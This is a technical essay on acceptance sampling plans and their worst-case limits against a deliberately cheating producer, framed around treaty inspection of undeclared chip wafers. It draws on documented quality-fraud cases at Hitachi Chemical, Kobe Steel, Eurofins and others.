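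Choosing lots at random improves on Intel's fixed skips, which a cheat could predict. DLA Troop Support suggests rolling a die. Whatever method the inspectors use, the contractor must not know which lots they will test until it has offered them.

Random selection can still leave a pattern. Under the rations rules, the inspector picks one lot at random from the next four. If the pick is lot 2, the next one comes from lots 3 to 6. The gap between tested lots is therefore one, two, three or four with equal probability, or 2.5 on average, so "one in four" means that the inspector tests 40% of lots in the long run. But the chance of being tested varies from lot to lot. It is 25% for the lot right after a tested one. If the inspector skips that lot, the chance rises to 33% for the next, then 50% for the third, and the fourth is certain to be tested if the first three were skipped.

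This rule is good for catching an honest fault because it never leaves more than three lots in a row untested. But a cheat who learns which lot the inspector picked before making up the next one would send the bad lot straight afterwards, with a 25% risk of it being tested. If the inspector instead drew separately for each lot, with a two-in-five chance of testing it, as ISO's description implies, the amount of testing would be the same and the risk would be 40% whenever the cheat sent the bad lot.

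A clean record adds no protection against a deliberate cheat. If an inspector chose lots at random from the first day and never changed the frequency, a fab would gain nothing by behaving well for a while. The fab has a reason to wait before cheating only because the scheme promises less inspection after ten good lots.

The rations programme also keeps some checks on skipped lots. Inspectors still review the records for every lot, and audit teams verify the records of randomly chosen lots. This would help against a careless cheat, but in a fab the same people could write the records and hide the wafers. The government's right to take product samples and hold them for possible later inspection is a stronger safeguard. If an inspector took five wafers from every lot and kept them under seal, the fab could not count on a skipped lot staying unexamined. The inspector could test only a few of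 the samples at first and go back to the rest if something looked wrong.

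## Outgoing quality limits, with stable and with hostile production

In the schemes described so far, the inspector accepts a lot or rejects it. Under rectifying inspection, the inspector also checks every item in a rejected lot and replaces the bad ones with good ones. Dodge and Romig built this step into their Bell System tables. It allows a different kind of guarantee, about the average share of bad items left after inspection.

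### Why middling quality gives the worst output

The average outgoing quality (AOQ) is the long-run share of bad items in everything that leaves inspection. After rectifying inspection, bad items remain only in the lots that passed, and only among the items that the inspector did not sample. If the process makes a share p of bad items, N is the lot size and n the sample size, then

$$\text{AOQ}(p) = p \times P(\text{accept}) \times \frac{N-n}{N}$$

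The table applies this to lots of 1,000 from a stable process, with the 45/0 plan and full inspection of every lot that fails.

| Share of bad items produced | Lots that pass the sample | Items inspected, on average | Share of bad items after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 79.8% | 24% | 0.38% |
| 1% | 63.6% | 39% | 0.61% |
| 2% | 40.3% | 62% | 0.77% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 91% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 99% | 0.08% |

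The last column rises and then falls. Good lots mostly pass, but they contain few bad items. Very bad lots nearly always fail, and the inspector then removes all their bad items. The worst output comes from lots in between, which have more bad items than good lots do but still pass fairly often. The peak, called the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), is 0.77% here and occurs when about 2.2% of the items the process makes are bad. The buyer can rely on this limit without knowing how good the producer is, as long as the process is stable.

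Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, objected to the cost of checking far more product than the AOQL requires when the process is much worse than that limit. A buyer who would accept 0.77% defective then pays for the inspection needed to reach 0.08%.

An AOQL also limits only the average outgoing quality, so it guarantees little about any one delivery. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, describes AOQL tables as suited to parts from different lots that are mixed in a common storeroom and drawn as needed. For a buyer who uses each lot separately, it recommends plans chosen by LTPD.

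### Dodge's plan for a production line

Lots are awkward on a conveyor belt, where items arrive one at a time. In 1943 Harold Dodge published a plan for this case, which statisticians call CSP-1. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Laboratories article, describes how it runs:

1. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are good.
2. The inspector then checks only a fraction f of the items and lets the others pass.
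3. When a checked item is bad, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

The inspector removes or corrects every bad item found in either phase. Skip-lot sampling is the same procedure applied to batches instead of items (SQC Online, *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1*).

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, a survey of such plans, gives Dodge's formulas. If each item is bad with probability p, independently of the others, the share of items inspected, F, follows from the average lengths of the two phases, as in skip-lot sampling. Bad items get through only among the rest, so the AOQ is p(1 − F):

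$$\text{AOQ}(p) = p \times \frac{(1-f)(1-p)^i}{f+(1-f)(1-p)^i}$$

With f = 0.1 and i = 100, the AOQ peaks at 1.09%, when about 2.1% of items are bad. When 5% are bad, it falls to 0.25%, because the inspector rarely sees 100 good items in a row.

Many pairs of i and f give the same AOQL, so Dodge chose between them by asking how long the inspector might take to notice a sudden deterioration during the sampling phase. If the share of bad items jumps to 10% and the inspector checks one item in ten, each item has a 1% chance of being both bad and checked, and the chance of finding a bad one reaches 90% after about 230 items.

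ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011) carried the US military's version of these plans into civilian use. ASTM has since replaced or withdrawn that edition. The standard requires a moving product, enough room and staff to check everything at short notice, a quick check that does not destroy the item, and a process that can produce stable quality. The supplier does the inspection, except where the standard specifies otherwise.

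### Parts per million

Chipmakers usually state outgoing quality in parts per million. They can estimate it from the samples they take after final test. Dividing the failures in those samples by the number of devices tested gives an estimate of p. Multiplying that estimate by the share of lots that passed approximates the AOQ, since failed lots go back for full testing.

Suppose a manufacturer samples 116 devices from each of 1,000 lots and finds four failures, each in a different lot. The estimated defect rate is 4/116,000, or 34 ppm, and multiplying it by the share of lots that passed, 996/1,000, still gives 34 ppm after rounding. With no failures, the manufacturer could say with 90% confidence that the rate was below about 20 ppm. At the same confidence, 116 good devices from a single lot show only that its rate is below about 20,000 ppm, so a figure in the tens of ppm has to pool many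 lots, often over months. Because the figure is an average for that period, a few bad lots could go unnoticed.

Manufacturers can also count the chips that customers send back as faulty and divide by the number shipped. This covers every chip sold instead of a sample, but misses the failures that customers never notice or never report.

Both figures count chips that fail, so undeclared chips that work would not raise them.

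### What a cheat does to Dodge's limit

Dodge's limit of 1.09% depends on statistical control. Real production can fall out of control without any dishonesty, since faults in a fab tend to come in groups. Sampath Kumar (1983), in *Note on MIL-STD-1235 (ORD) Continuous Sampling Procedures for Markov-Dependent Processes*, showed that when a bad item makes the next one more likely to be bad, the true limit is higher than the one stated for these plans.

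Lieberman's *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (1953) dropped the assumption of stable production and proved that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit, though a different one. The easiest way to find it is to work out what a cheat would do.

The cheat can see whether the inspector is checking every item. During full checking, it sends only good items, since a bad one would be caught and would make the phase longer. After i good items, the inspector starts checking each item with probability f, and the cheat switches to sending only bad ones. The inspector checks one item in 1/f on average, so an average of 1/f − 1 bad items get through before one is caught and replaced. The inspector then returns to full checking, and the cheat goes back to sending good items.

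The cycle lasts i + 1/f items on average and lets 1/f − 1 bad ones through, so the share of bad items in the output is

$$\frac{1/f-1}{i+1/f} = \frac{1-f}{1+if}$$

With f = 0.1 and i = 100, nine bad items get through in every 110, or 8.2%, which is seven and a half times Dodge's limit.

No other strategy does better in the long run. Each bad item sent during the sampling phase has a 10% chance of ending it, so nine get through per phase on average, however the cheat spaces them. Sending good items in between lengthens the cycle and so lowers the share of bad items in the output. This maximum share is the unrestricted AOQL, the limit when the producer may choose each item's quality knowing the state of the inspection.

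The gap between the two limits depends heavily on the plan.

| Fraction checked while sampling, f | Good items needed first, i | AOQL with a stable process | Unrestricted AOQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 100 | 0.28% | 0.98% |
| 1/10 | 100 | 1.09% | 8.2% |
| 1/50 | 100 | 2.1% | 32.7% |
| 1/10 | 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.89% |

Reducing the sampling rate from one item in ten to one in fifty doubles Dodge's limit but quadruples the unrestricted limit. This light sampling keeps inspection costs low for an honest producer.

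Changes meant to spare honest producers let a cheat get more bad items through. Under CSP-2, which Dodge and a colleague introduced in 1951, full checking resumes only if the inspector finds a second bad item soon after the first during sampling. With the same strategy, a cheat can then get 18 bad items through in every 120, or 15%.

The way the inspector picks items also matters. Hryniewicz lists three ways of sampling at a rate of one in ten: checking each item with probability 1/10, taking one at random from every ten, or taking every tenth. For a stable process they are equivalent, but a cheat can predict which items the third method will check and keep the other 90% of the output bad forever. ASTM advises inspectors to vary the interval "somewhat", which is a weak defence if the cheat can guess roughly when the next check is due.

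In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) proposed two plans that divide production in the sampling phase into segments of k = 1/f items. The inspector checks one random item from each segment. If that item is bad, the inspector rejects the whole segment under CSP-4, or checks the rest of the segment and replaces the bad items under CSP-5. Full checking then resumes.

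This changes the cheat's best strategy. If all ten items in a segment are bad, the inspector is certain to find one and remove the rest, so the cheat gets nothing through. If only one is bad, nine segments in ten pass, but each carries just one bad item. For CSP-5 with k = 10 and i = 100, the best mixture is a little over two bad items per segment. The unrestricted AOQL falls from 8.2% to 5.4%, and for CSP-4 it is 5.7%. Both limits are still about five times what a buyer would expect from CSP-1 using Dodge's formula.

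### A limit that holds whatever the producer does

In 1945 the statisticians Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published plans designed from the start to do without statistical control. The simplest one works on groups of items in production order:

1. The inspector divides the group into N segments of k items each.
2. Going through the segments in order, the inspector checks one random item from each, replaces it if it is bad, and counts the bad ones.
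3. If the count reaches m, the inspector checks every item in all the remaining segments and replaces the bad ones.
4. The inspector then starts again with the next group.

Unlike CSP-1, this plan never lightens inspection after a clean run. The count starts at zero for each group, and the producer is allowed only m finds.

Girshick gave a short proof that the average share of bad items left behind cannot exceed

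$$\frac{k-1}{k}\times\frac{m}{N}$$

Let p_j be the share of bad items in segment j before inspection. Let x_j be 1 if the checked item is bad and 0 if it is good, and let D_j be the number of bad items left in the segment afterwards. The inspector is equally likely to pick any of the k items, so x_j equals p_j on average. The segment had kp_j bad items to begin with, and the inspector removed x_j of them, so

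$$x_j + D_j = k p_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad E[D_j] = (k-1)\,p_j = (k-1)\,E[x_j]$$

On average, k − 1 bad items remain for every one the inspector finds. The quantity (k−1)x_j − D_j averages zero in every segment, however many bad items the producer put there.

The inspector may stop sampling early, after n segments, and the proof has to deal with that. If the inspector sampled all N segments, the quantities would add up to zero on average. The segments after the stopping point would also contribute zero on average, because the inspector decides to stop before drawing anything from them. What is left, the sum over the first n segments, must therefore average zero too:

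$$E\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\right] = (k-1)\,E\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j\right] \le (k-1)\,m$$

The inequality holds because the inspector checks everything after m finds, so no bad items remain past that point. The whole group of kN items therefore contains at most (k−1)m bad items on average, which gives the bound.

Girshick treats the p_j as fixed in advance, but the argument also works if the producer sees each result before deciding how to fill the next segment, because the average is still zero at every step. It requires only that the producer cannot change a segment after the inspector has drawn from it.

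In the running example of 1,000 wafers, suppose k = 10, m = 1 and N = 100. The inspector checks one random wafer from each segment of ten and, after finding the first undeclared one, checks every wafer in the remaining segments. The bound is 0.9 × 1/100, or 0.9%, so at most nine undeclared wafers remain on average, however many the fab makes and however it arranges them. For CSP-1 with f = 0.1 to give the same limit against a cheat, the inspector would have to see 990 good wafers in a row before sampling could start.

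The next table compares the two plans. The first five rows assume a stable process.

| Share of bad items produced | Left after CSP-1 (f = 0.1, i = 100) | Left after the Wald and Wolfowitz plan (k = 10, m = 1, N = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| 1% | 0.77% | 0.57% |
| 2% | 1.09% | 0.78% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.89% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | 0.90% |
| Worst that a cheat can arrange | 8.2% | 0.90% |

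Under the Wald and Wolfowitz plan, outgoing quality keeps getting worse as incoming quality does, and is worst when every item is bad. Hryniewicz reports that a later statistician, Shahani, identified this weakness. If all 1,000 wafers were undeclared, the inspector would find one in the first segment, leave its nine neighbours alone, and replace the other 990. The nine stay because the plan is for goods that keep moving, and an inspector cannot always go back to items that have already passed.

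If the items are still on hand, the inspector can go back and check the entire group once the count reaches m, as Shahani proposed. In the running example, this would leave at most 3.5 undeclared wafers on average, instead of nine.

Ordinary rectifying inspection of a complete lot is also safe against a cheat, for the same reason. With the 45/0 plan and all 1,000 wafers available, the inspector misses 20 undeclared wafers 39.5% of the time and otherwise replaces all of them, so 7.9 remain on average. To one decimal place, that is the maximum for any number of hidden wafers. To achieve this limit, the inspector checks only 45 of an honest fab's wafers, compared with 100 under the Wald and Wolfowitz plan, but has to hold the whole lot until the sample is done. Dodge's continuous plan fails against a cheat because it lightens inspection after a good run and lets the producer see when the lighter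 inspection begins.

### Maxwell's demon

Wald and Wolfowitz illustrated their guarantee with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature from physics that can sort gas molecules one by one. If the demon went to work in a factory, they wrote in a passage that Girshick quotes, "he would be unsuccessful in an effort to cause the AOQL to be exceeded."

Girshick agreed, but added that the demon could still win because the guarantee covers only an average. The demon can make individual batches so uneven that the average means little to whoever receives them.

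Suppose only two segments in a group contain undeclared wafers, one with all ten undeclared and one with five out of ten. If the full segment comes first, the inspector is certain to find an undeclared wafer there, replaces it and checks everything afterwards, so nine undeclared wafers always remain. If the half-full segment comes first, the inspector finds one there half the time, and four remain. The other half of the time, all five get through, the inspector then finds one in the full segment, and 14 remain. The average is nine in either order. Girshick pointed out that a demon who wants the most variable output should put the segments with the fewest bad items first and those with the most last.

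The same trade-off appears when the fab has 20 undeclared wafers to hide among the 1,000.

| How the fab places the 20 wafers | Undeclared wafers left, on average | Chance that all 20 get through |
|---|---|---|
| All of the wafers in 2 segments | 9.0 | 0% |
| 5 in each of 4 segments | 8.4 | 6.3% |
| 2 in each of 10 segments | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 1 in each of 20 segments | 7.9 | 12.2% |

If the fab needs all 20, it should choose the last row, although that row has the lowest average. The average number left is always nine times the chance that the inspector finds at least one, because each find leaves nine behind on average. The first row has the worst AOQ for the inspector, even though the fab is caught every time. For a treaty inspector, a high detection probability is a different goal from a low AOQ, and a plan that does well on one can do badly on the other.

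*A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) returned to the problem of uneven output. Girshick had developed a plan closely related to Wald and Wolfowitz's for the US Census Bureau, to control punched-card errors in its Foreign Trade Division. The plan used m = 16 and N = 400. The inspector checked one card in 20 from operators whose work was poor and one in 50 from those whose work was good. The bound was 3.8% for the stricter rate and 3.9% for the lighter one, which took 60% less checking. The bureau expected error rates to stay below 2% almost always, and chose a loose limit to reduce checking.

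The sampling rate hardly affects the limit because the factor (k−1)/k is close to 1 for any large k. It mainly affects how long the average takes to show. Girshick warned that when k is large, "the long run may be very long indeed." If the inspector in the running example kept the same m and N but used segments of 100 wafers instead of ten, the bound would still be about 1%. But it would apply to a group of 10,000 wafers, and the fab could expect to get up to 99 undeclared wafers through before the inspector's first find.

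Another of Girshick's plans gives a producer credit for a good record. The inspector again checks one item per segment, but starts full inspection only when the number of bad items found reaches h + s × (segments checked so far). The long-run limit is about s(k−1)/k. For a stable process, no plan with the same limit needs less checking. But Girshick noted that after a long clean stretch, a great deal of bad material can pass before the inspector notices.

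Suppose h = 5, s = 0.01 and k = 10. A producer that sends only bad items from the start gets six segments through before full inspection begins, leaving 54 bad items. A producer that first sends 10,000 good items gets 16 bad segments through and leaves 144. The long-run limit holds in both cases, because the 10,000 good items keep the average down. Girshick's remedy was a lower boundary at which the inspector restarts the count from zero. If that boundary is as far below zero as h is above it, the most bad items a cheat can leave falls to about 99. A treaty that limited undeclared wafers as a share of output would have the same problem, since a fab could make room for a large hidden batch by increasing its declared output.

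### What the inspector must be able to do

The guarantee also depends on how the inspector tests items. Mikami notes in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* that Dodge's plan applies only to characteristics that an inspector can check without destroying the item. The Wald and Wolfowitz plan has the same restriction, because finding one defective item can require checking hundreds more. Under either plan, the inspector could compare the pattern on a wafer with the declared design if the fab could still use the wafer afterward, but could not take chips apart layer by layer.

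The AOQL also depends on removing the undeclared wafers that the check finds, so an agreement would have to let the inspector take them out of circulation. If the wafers found during sampling stay in the output, the bound for the running example rises from nine to ten, according to Girshick's 1954 formula. If those found during full inspection also stay, there is no bound, and the inspection only counts them.

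The limit also depends on full inspection working. Girshick doubted that it usually does, because the size of the task tends to make people careless. If all 1,000 wafers were undeclared and the inspector's check caught only 90% of them, the first find would come almost at once, but the full inspection that followed would miss about 99 wafers. In all, more than 100 would remain, rather than nine.

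### Whether the worst case is realistic

Industrial statisticians have often criticised the unrestricted AOQL for describing what Hryniewicz calls "hardly realistic conditions". The figure of 8.2% is for a producer who switches from perfect to worthless output the moment the inspector relaxes, and back again the moment full checking resumes. A worn tool cannot do this because its wear does not depend on the inspector's schedule.

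White (1965), in *Markovian Decision Models for the Evaluation of a Large Class*, explicitly treated inspection as a decision problem in which Nature, meaning the production process, chooses when to submit bad items and can make the worst possible choices for the inspector. He then used linear programming to find the highest share of bad items that Nature could get through under each of Dodge's plans and the many plans derived from them. Hryniewicz describes White's opponent as an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector.

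In 1964 the statistician Hillier proposed a milder model, which Hryniewicz considers much more realistic. In this model, the process runs at an acceptable level and then suddenly gets worse. Hillier asked how many bad items could pass after the change, beyond those the AOQL already allows. For CSP-1 with f = 0.1 and i = 100, his formula gives about 8.4 extra items, which a buyer who takes thousands of parts a month can tolerate.

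Hillier's 8.4 and the demon's nine come from almost the same event, a sudden run of bad items while the inspector is checking one in ten. In Hillier's model the process goes bad once, while the demon's goes bad every 110 items and recovers in time for each round of full checking. So the dispute is about whether the quality of the items is linked to the state of the inspection.

Hillier's assumption is clearly better for an honest factory, because a buyer who planned for a hostile one would demand far more inspection than the risk justified.

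A fab that wants to hide wafers only needs to know whether the inspector is checking every wafer or one in ten, which anyone standing near the inspection station could see. Under ASTM's rules, the supplier carries out the inspection itself and would know anyway. ASTM also gave the buyer the right to make the supplier change how it schedules its own earlier checks if the goods that arrive during full checking do not represent what will arrive during sampling. The clause seems to be aimed at suppliers who sort their goods before full inspection but not before sampling. A supplier might use this mild form of the demon's strategy just to get through full inspection quickly.

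But the demon is an unrealistic model of a cheat because it does not mind getting caught. In the calculation for CSP-1, the inspector finds a bad item every 110 items, replaces it, and continues indefinitely. A fab bound by an agreement would face an accusation after the first find. Sakamoto and Kurano later added inspection and penalty costs to a model like White's, which Hryniewicz describes as a stochastic game, but they aimed to find the best inspection plan, not to judge a state's willingness to break a treaty.

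If the first find ends the cheating, the fab never reaches the long-run share of 8.2%, and i hardly matters to it, because it can make 100 declared wafers first at no disadvantage. Its chance of success depends mainly on the sampling fraction f. With one wafer in ten checked, a fab that waits for the sampling phase gets all 20 undeclared wafers through 12% of the time. With one in fifty checked, it succeeds 67% of the time.

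## How a producer can defeat sampling without beating the arithmetic

Every detection probability in the running example assumes that the 1,000 wafers are the fab's whole output, that the draw is random, that someone actually runs the test, and that the record shows what the test found. A cheat who can break any one of these assumptions can ignore the OC curve. In commerce, the producer usually draws the sample, runs the test and keeps the record itself. The Department of Defense wrote MIL-STD-105E for contractors to use on their own output, and pointed out that a contractor "accepting" a lot under one of the standard's plans did not commit the government to accept it.

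The best-documented case close to the chip industry is Hitachi Chemical, which made batteries, car parts and chip materials. Hitachi Chemical's *当社製品における不適切な検査等に関する特別調査委員会の報告書について* (2018) reports that a committee of two lawyers, a professor and one of the company's outside directors found deliberate misconduct in 42 of the company's 127 products. The misconduct affected 13.9% of group sales and 2,329 customers, counting a customer once for each type of product. The chip materials involved included the compound that encases a finished chip, the film that bonds the chip to its base and the slurry that polishes wafers.

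### What goes into the lot

Under MIL-STD-105E, each lot should contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. The contractor forms the lots, labels them and keeps them intact. In a specification for demolition materials, the U.S. Department of Defense says that a sample represents only the quantity it came from, not earlier or later output. An inspector who draws a sample from 1,000 declared wafers therefore learns nothing about wafers the fab did not declare.

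Producers sometimes ship goods that do not match their paperwork. In 2026 the Japanese motor maker Nidec disclosed that investigators had found unauthorised products in its shipments, breaches of its rules on changes to production, and problems with data on where products were made, according to dpa-AFX's *Nidec Discloses Investigation Committee Report On Quality-Related Misconduct At Production Sites*.

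A closer parallel to the problem of undeclared wafers is a case that is still only an allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Key Nvidia and Intel supplier raided over alleged China origin fraud* reports that Taiwanese investigators raided Unimicron, which makes circuit boards and chip substrates, on 28 August 2026. Prosecutors suspect that it brought boards made in China back to Taiwan and relabelled them as Taiwanese. Unimicron says it is cooperating. If the allegation is true, the boards could all have worked perfectly, and testing more of them would not have revealed where they were made.

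Resubmission is another weak point, and ISO lists resubmitted lots among the cases where an AQL's protection may not hold. Suppose the fab resubmits the same 1,000 wafers after each rejection, with all 20 undeclared ones still there. Under the 45/0 plan, the lot has a 39.5% chance of passing on the first try, 63% within two tries and 92% within five. The switching rules ignore resubmitted lots, so the later rejections don't count toward tightened inspection.

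Splitting a rejected lot has a similar effect. A U.S. Department of Defense specification for resistors lets a manufacturer whose inspection lot has failed a solderability test retest each of its production lots separately and ship those that pass. This is sensible when the defects come from a single production lot. But suppose a fab has put one undeclared wafer in each of 20 lots of 25, and the inspector rejects the combined lot, then tests five wafers from each of the 20. Each lot would pass 80% of the time, so on average 16 of the 20 undeclared wafers would ship.

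### Choosing the sample

MIL-STD-105E defines a sample as items selected at random without regard to their quality. It also allows the inspector to draw them while the producer is still assembling the lot. If the fab can watch, it can wait until the inspector has taken the 45th and last wafer, then put undeclared wafers among those still to come. On average, 21 wafers follow the last one drawn, and there is room for all 20 undeclared wafers 39.5% of the time. The fab would have the same 39.5% chance of escaping an ordinary draw, but with a 60.5% risk of being caught. Here that risk is zero, because the fab can wait for the next lot of 1,000 if there is too little room.

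At Hitachi Chemical, the quality assurance department chose its own samples. One type of industrial battery was supposed to be sampled at random each month for a capacity test. From 2008 at the latest until August 2018, staff first measured batteries' voltage and internal resistance, then tested the ones they judged would pass. They also asked the production department for several batteries and tested them side by side until one passed. When customers came to watch a test, staff used batteries they had set aside because they had shown a high capacity earlier. At another site, which made mechanical fuses, staff replaced failing samples with parts from an older lot that had passed.

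The effect of this kind of interference is easy to calculate. Suppose an inspector applies the 116/0 plan to the fab's 1,000 wafers, of which 20 are undeclared. Whenever the draw picks an undeclared wafer, the fab manages to substitute a declared one with probability s. If P(k) is the chance that an honest draw would include exactly k of the 20, the inspector finds nothing with probability

$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{k=0}^{20} P(k)\, s^{k}$$

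because the fab has to succeed k times. The middle column of the table uses this formula. The last column assumes that the fab relies on a single trick, such as getting the list of selected wafers in advance, which works for every wafer or for none.

| Chance s that the fab keeps an undeclared wafer out | Detection probability, each swap succeeds or fails separately | Detection probability, one trick protects all 20 |
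|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest draw) | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 69.9% | 45.9% |
| 0.9 | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, a sample of 116 with s = 0.9 gives about the same chance of detection as a sample of 12 without cheating. With s = 0.5, the inspector needs about 230 wafers to get back to a 91.7% chance. With s = 0.9, an inspector who tested all 1,000 wafers would still fail to find any of the 20 about 12% of the time. If the same trick protects every wafer, no sample size can raise the detection probability above 1 − s.

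Hitachi Chemical's staff had to guess from a voltage reading which batteries would fail, but a fab knows which of its wafers are undeclared. For a fab, s therefore depends only on how much access it has to the sample selection.

### Fabricated tests and copied records

A customer and its supplier usually agree on which tests the supplier will run, and the supplier sends a certificate with the results. In many of the Hitachi Chemical cases, nobody had run the test. For a chip-bonding film sold to one customer, staff made up the results for bond strength, peel strength and flow from about June 2015 to July 2018. For the encapsulating compounds, they sometimes did the tests and then altered the results with a formula they had programmed in advance. They also derived results from other tests or from the raw material makers' figures.

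Staff elsewhere in the company tested some lots and invented results for the others. The specification for one group of hardeners required certain tests on every lot, but from 2005 at the latest the site tested only about one lot in five. Its customers were in effect relying on a skip-lot scheme that they had never agreed to. For copper-clad laminates, the sheets used to make circuit boards, staff tested one lot and copied its results to others made from the same coated cloth and copper foil on the same press. Such lots are probably alike, but the customers had paid for separate tests and could not see that the results for several lots came from testing only one.

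Leaving a failed result out of the record has the same effect on the inspector as keeping the bad item out of the sample, so the table's values of s apply here too. In 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter to Eurofins, a laboratory that tests drugs for other companies. BioSpace's *FDA issues warning over Eurofins’ selective recording that 'compromises' data* reports that some analysts recorded microbiological test results only in certain circumstances.

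Eurofins was an outside laboratory, so moving the test away from the producer does not rule out cheating. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Moves to Strip Chinese Lab of Telecom Equipment Vetting Power* (2026) describes another case, in which SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China, admitted submitting reports with data copied from other reports. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found 33 product registrations that had apparently relied on identical SLG-CPC reports, some for entirely different products. Anyone who compares the reports can see the copying, but a customer who sees only its own report would find nothing odd.

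Mitsubishi Electric, which makes products from train air conditioning to power semiconductors, had both kinds of problem. Mitsubishi Electric (2022) lists tests that staff did not carry out and improper entries in records at its Kobe Works. Investigators were then still working on 14 sites, including the Power Device Works. The company's *Update on Investigation into Improper Quality Control Practices* (2022) announced in October that they had finished investigating all 22 sites.

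### Counterfeit chips in a mixed delivery

Counterfeit chips are probably the closest thing in ordinary commerce to undeclared wafers, because somebody put them in the shipment on purpose and many of them work. They mainly affect buyers who cannot get a part from its maker and turn to a broker. A broker may fill an order from several sources, so one delivery can mix genuine chips with used ones that somebody has cleaned and re-marked. A dishonest seller can also put the genuine chips at the start of the reel, where a careless buyer takes the sample.

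SAE International, the aerospace industry's standards body, has two main standards for dealing with counterfeit parts. AS6081 covers how independent distributors avoid, detect and dispose of counterfeits. Its current revision, AS6081A, dates from April 2023, according to SAE's *Compliance Verification Criterion Standard for AS6081A* (2024). *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) covers how laboratories test parts that came through a broker or can't be traced back to their maker.

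PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessors from an American accreditation body, summarises the sampling rules in revision A of AS6171. The laboratory uses the zero-failure plans from MIL-PRF-38535, including those for small lots, but a "failure" means a sign that the part is counterfeit. The laboratory stops testing as soon as it finds a suspect part. The customer can then reject the lot or have testing continue on a larger sample or on every part.

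PJLA also lists requirements that suit a search for undeclared wafers much better than ordinary quality control does. The laboratory has to help the customer tell a quality problem from a counterfeit, and report the two differently. One conclusive sign can be enough to identify a counterfeit, such as a completely different die inside the package or no die at all.

To judge whether a part is genuine, the laboratory compares it with an authentic sample or the datasheet limits. If it has neither, it checks whether the parts in the lot are consistent with one another. This works when a few fakes are mixed in with genuine parts, but a lot made up entirely of the same fake would also look consistent.

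Lots that are not uniform also weaken the sampling. Suppose a delivery of 1,000 chips contains 940 with one date code and 60 with another, and six of the 60 are counterfeit. MIL-STD-105E allows the sample to be divided in proportion to the size of each part of the lot. A sample of 116 chips would then include seven from the smaller group and miss all six counterfeits 46% of the time. If the buyer treats the 60 as a separate lot, as the rule on lot formation implies, the military small-lot plan with an LTPD of 5% requires a sample of 32, which reduces the chance of missing all six to 0.8%.

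Matching date codes only help if they are real. Whoever re-marks a chip can give it any date code, so 1,000 identical markings are weak evidence of a uniform lot. The laboratory also tests the parts its customer sends, so if the customer is the broker selling them, the broker decides what reaches the laboratory unless somebody else controls the draw.

### How long the frauds lasted

The known cases suggest that a producer can keep up this kind of cheating even though auditors visit, lots leave a paper trail, and employees talk.

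| Case | Started | Lasted about | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Steel, metal products | 1970s | 40 years | The company checked a year of its own shipments |
| Hitachi Chemical, metal car parts | 1970s | 40 years | Investigation after the battery case |
| Hitachi Chemical, laminates | 1993 or earlier | 25 years | Investigation after the battery case |
| Hitachi Chemical, one chip-bonding film | 2015 | 3 years | Investigation after the battery case |
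| Eurofins, one laboratory | February 2025 | 16 months | FDA inspectors visited |

Kobe Steel itself gave the starting date of its falsification, according to Insurance Journal (2018), and Kobe Steel (2018) describes the check of shipments that exposed it. Workers and managers at nine sites took part, and 525 customers were affected, according to the BBC's *Kobe blames poor controls and profit focus for data breach*. Kageyama's *Kobe Steel chief steps down over massive fake data scandal* reports that a later investigation found 163 more cases and that two executives had known without telling the board. More recently, a wire manufacturer agreed to pay about $1 million over allegations that it skipped required tests on products for the US Navy for ten years (Lotshaw, 2026, *Contractor Will Pay $1M To Settle Claims Over Testing Lapses*).

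These cases are a biased sample, because frauds that auditors stop early rarely lead to a public inquiry and nobody can count the ones that never came out. But the cases show that audits, paper trails and employees can all fail to stop a fraud for decades at a large company with professional customers.

In early 2018, Hitachi Chemical's auditors checked its Japanese plants specifically for falsified certificates. They typically looked at one record per product, sometimes the one the plant had already chosen for its self-audit, and did not always compare it with the raw data. They reported no problems in May, and top management learned of the battery fraud in June. Traceability was more useful afterwards, for identifying who had received the goods. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the company's count of affected customers rose from 500 in June to 2,400 in November.

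The company's whistleblower line, which had existed since 2004, also revealed none of the misconduct that the committee found. Employees thought it was for complaints such as harassment, doubted that anything would change, or feared losing their anonymity. The committee, an outside body, then sent a questionnaire to 9,877 employees, and 98.6% answered. Of these, 346 reported knowing of misconduct in products other than the industrial batteries. This is the best evidence for relying on insiders, although by then the company had already admitted the first fraud and its president was urging staff to speak up.

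Senior managers also had a chance to stop it. In 2008 the head of the audit committee asked whether the company was skipping tests, and the plants admitted to 33 breaches of customer agreements. In 21 of them, staff had reported data without testing anything. The president called it a crime against customers, but nobody told them. When the company started doing the missing tests on its encapsulating compounds, the real results did not match the invented ones it had been sending. Staff could not explain the difference, so they began altering the real results.

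Outsiders who came in person did better. In November 2008, a customer visiting one plant discovered falsified results for car parts. The plant had not mentioned this falsification when it reported its breaches weeks earlier. At Eurofins, an FDA inspector saw a microbiologist fail to record results. But a visit is only useful if the visitor sees something the host has not arranged. Hitachi Chemical, for example, had good batteries ready for customers who came to watch.

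Later investigators also depend on the company for evidence. Hitachi Chemical's committee could not compel anyone to cooperate, generally assumed that the documents it received were authentic, and left out the subsidiaries and overseas plants for lack of time. In a 2024 case at Panasonic's components business, the outside committee relied on the company's own inspection results instead of investigating the whole company itself, according to Panasonic (2024).

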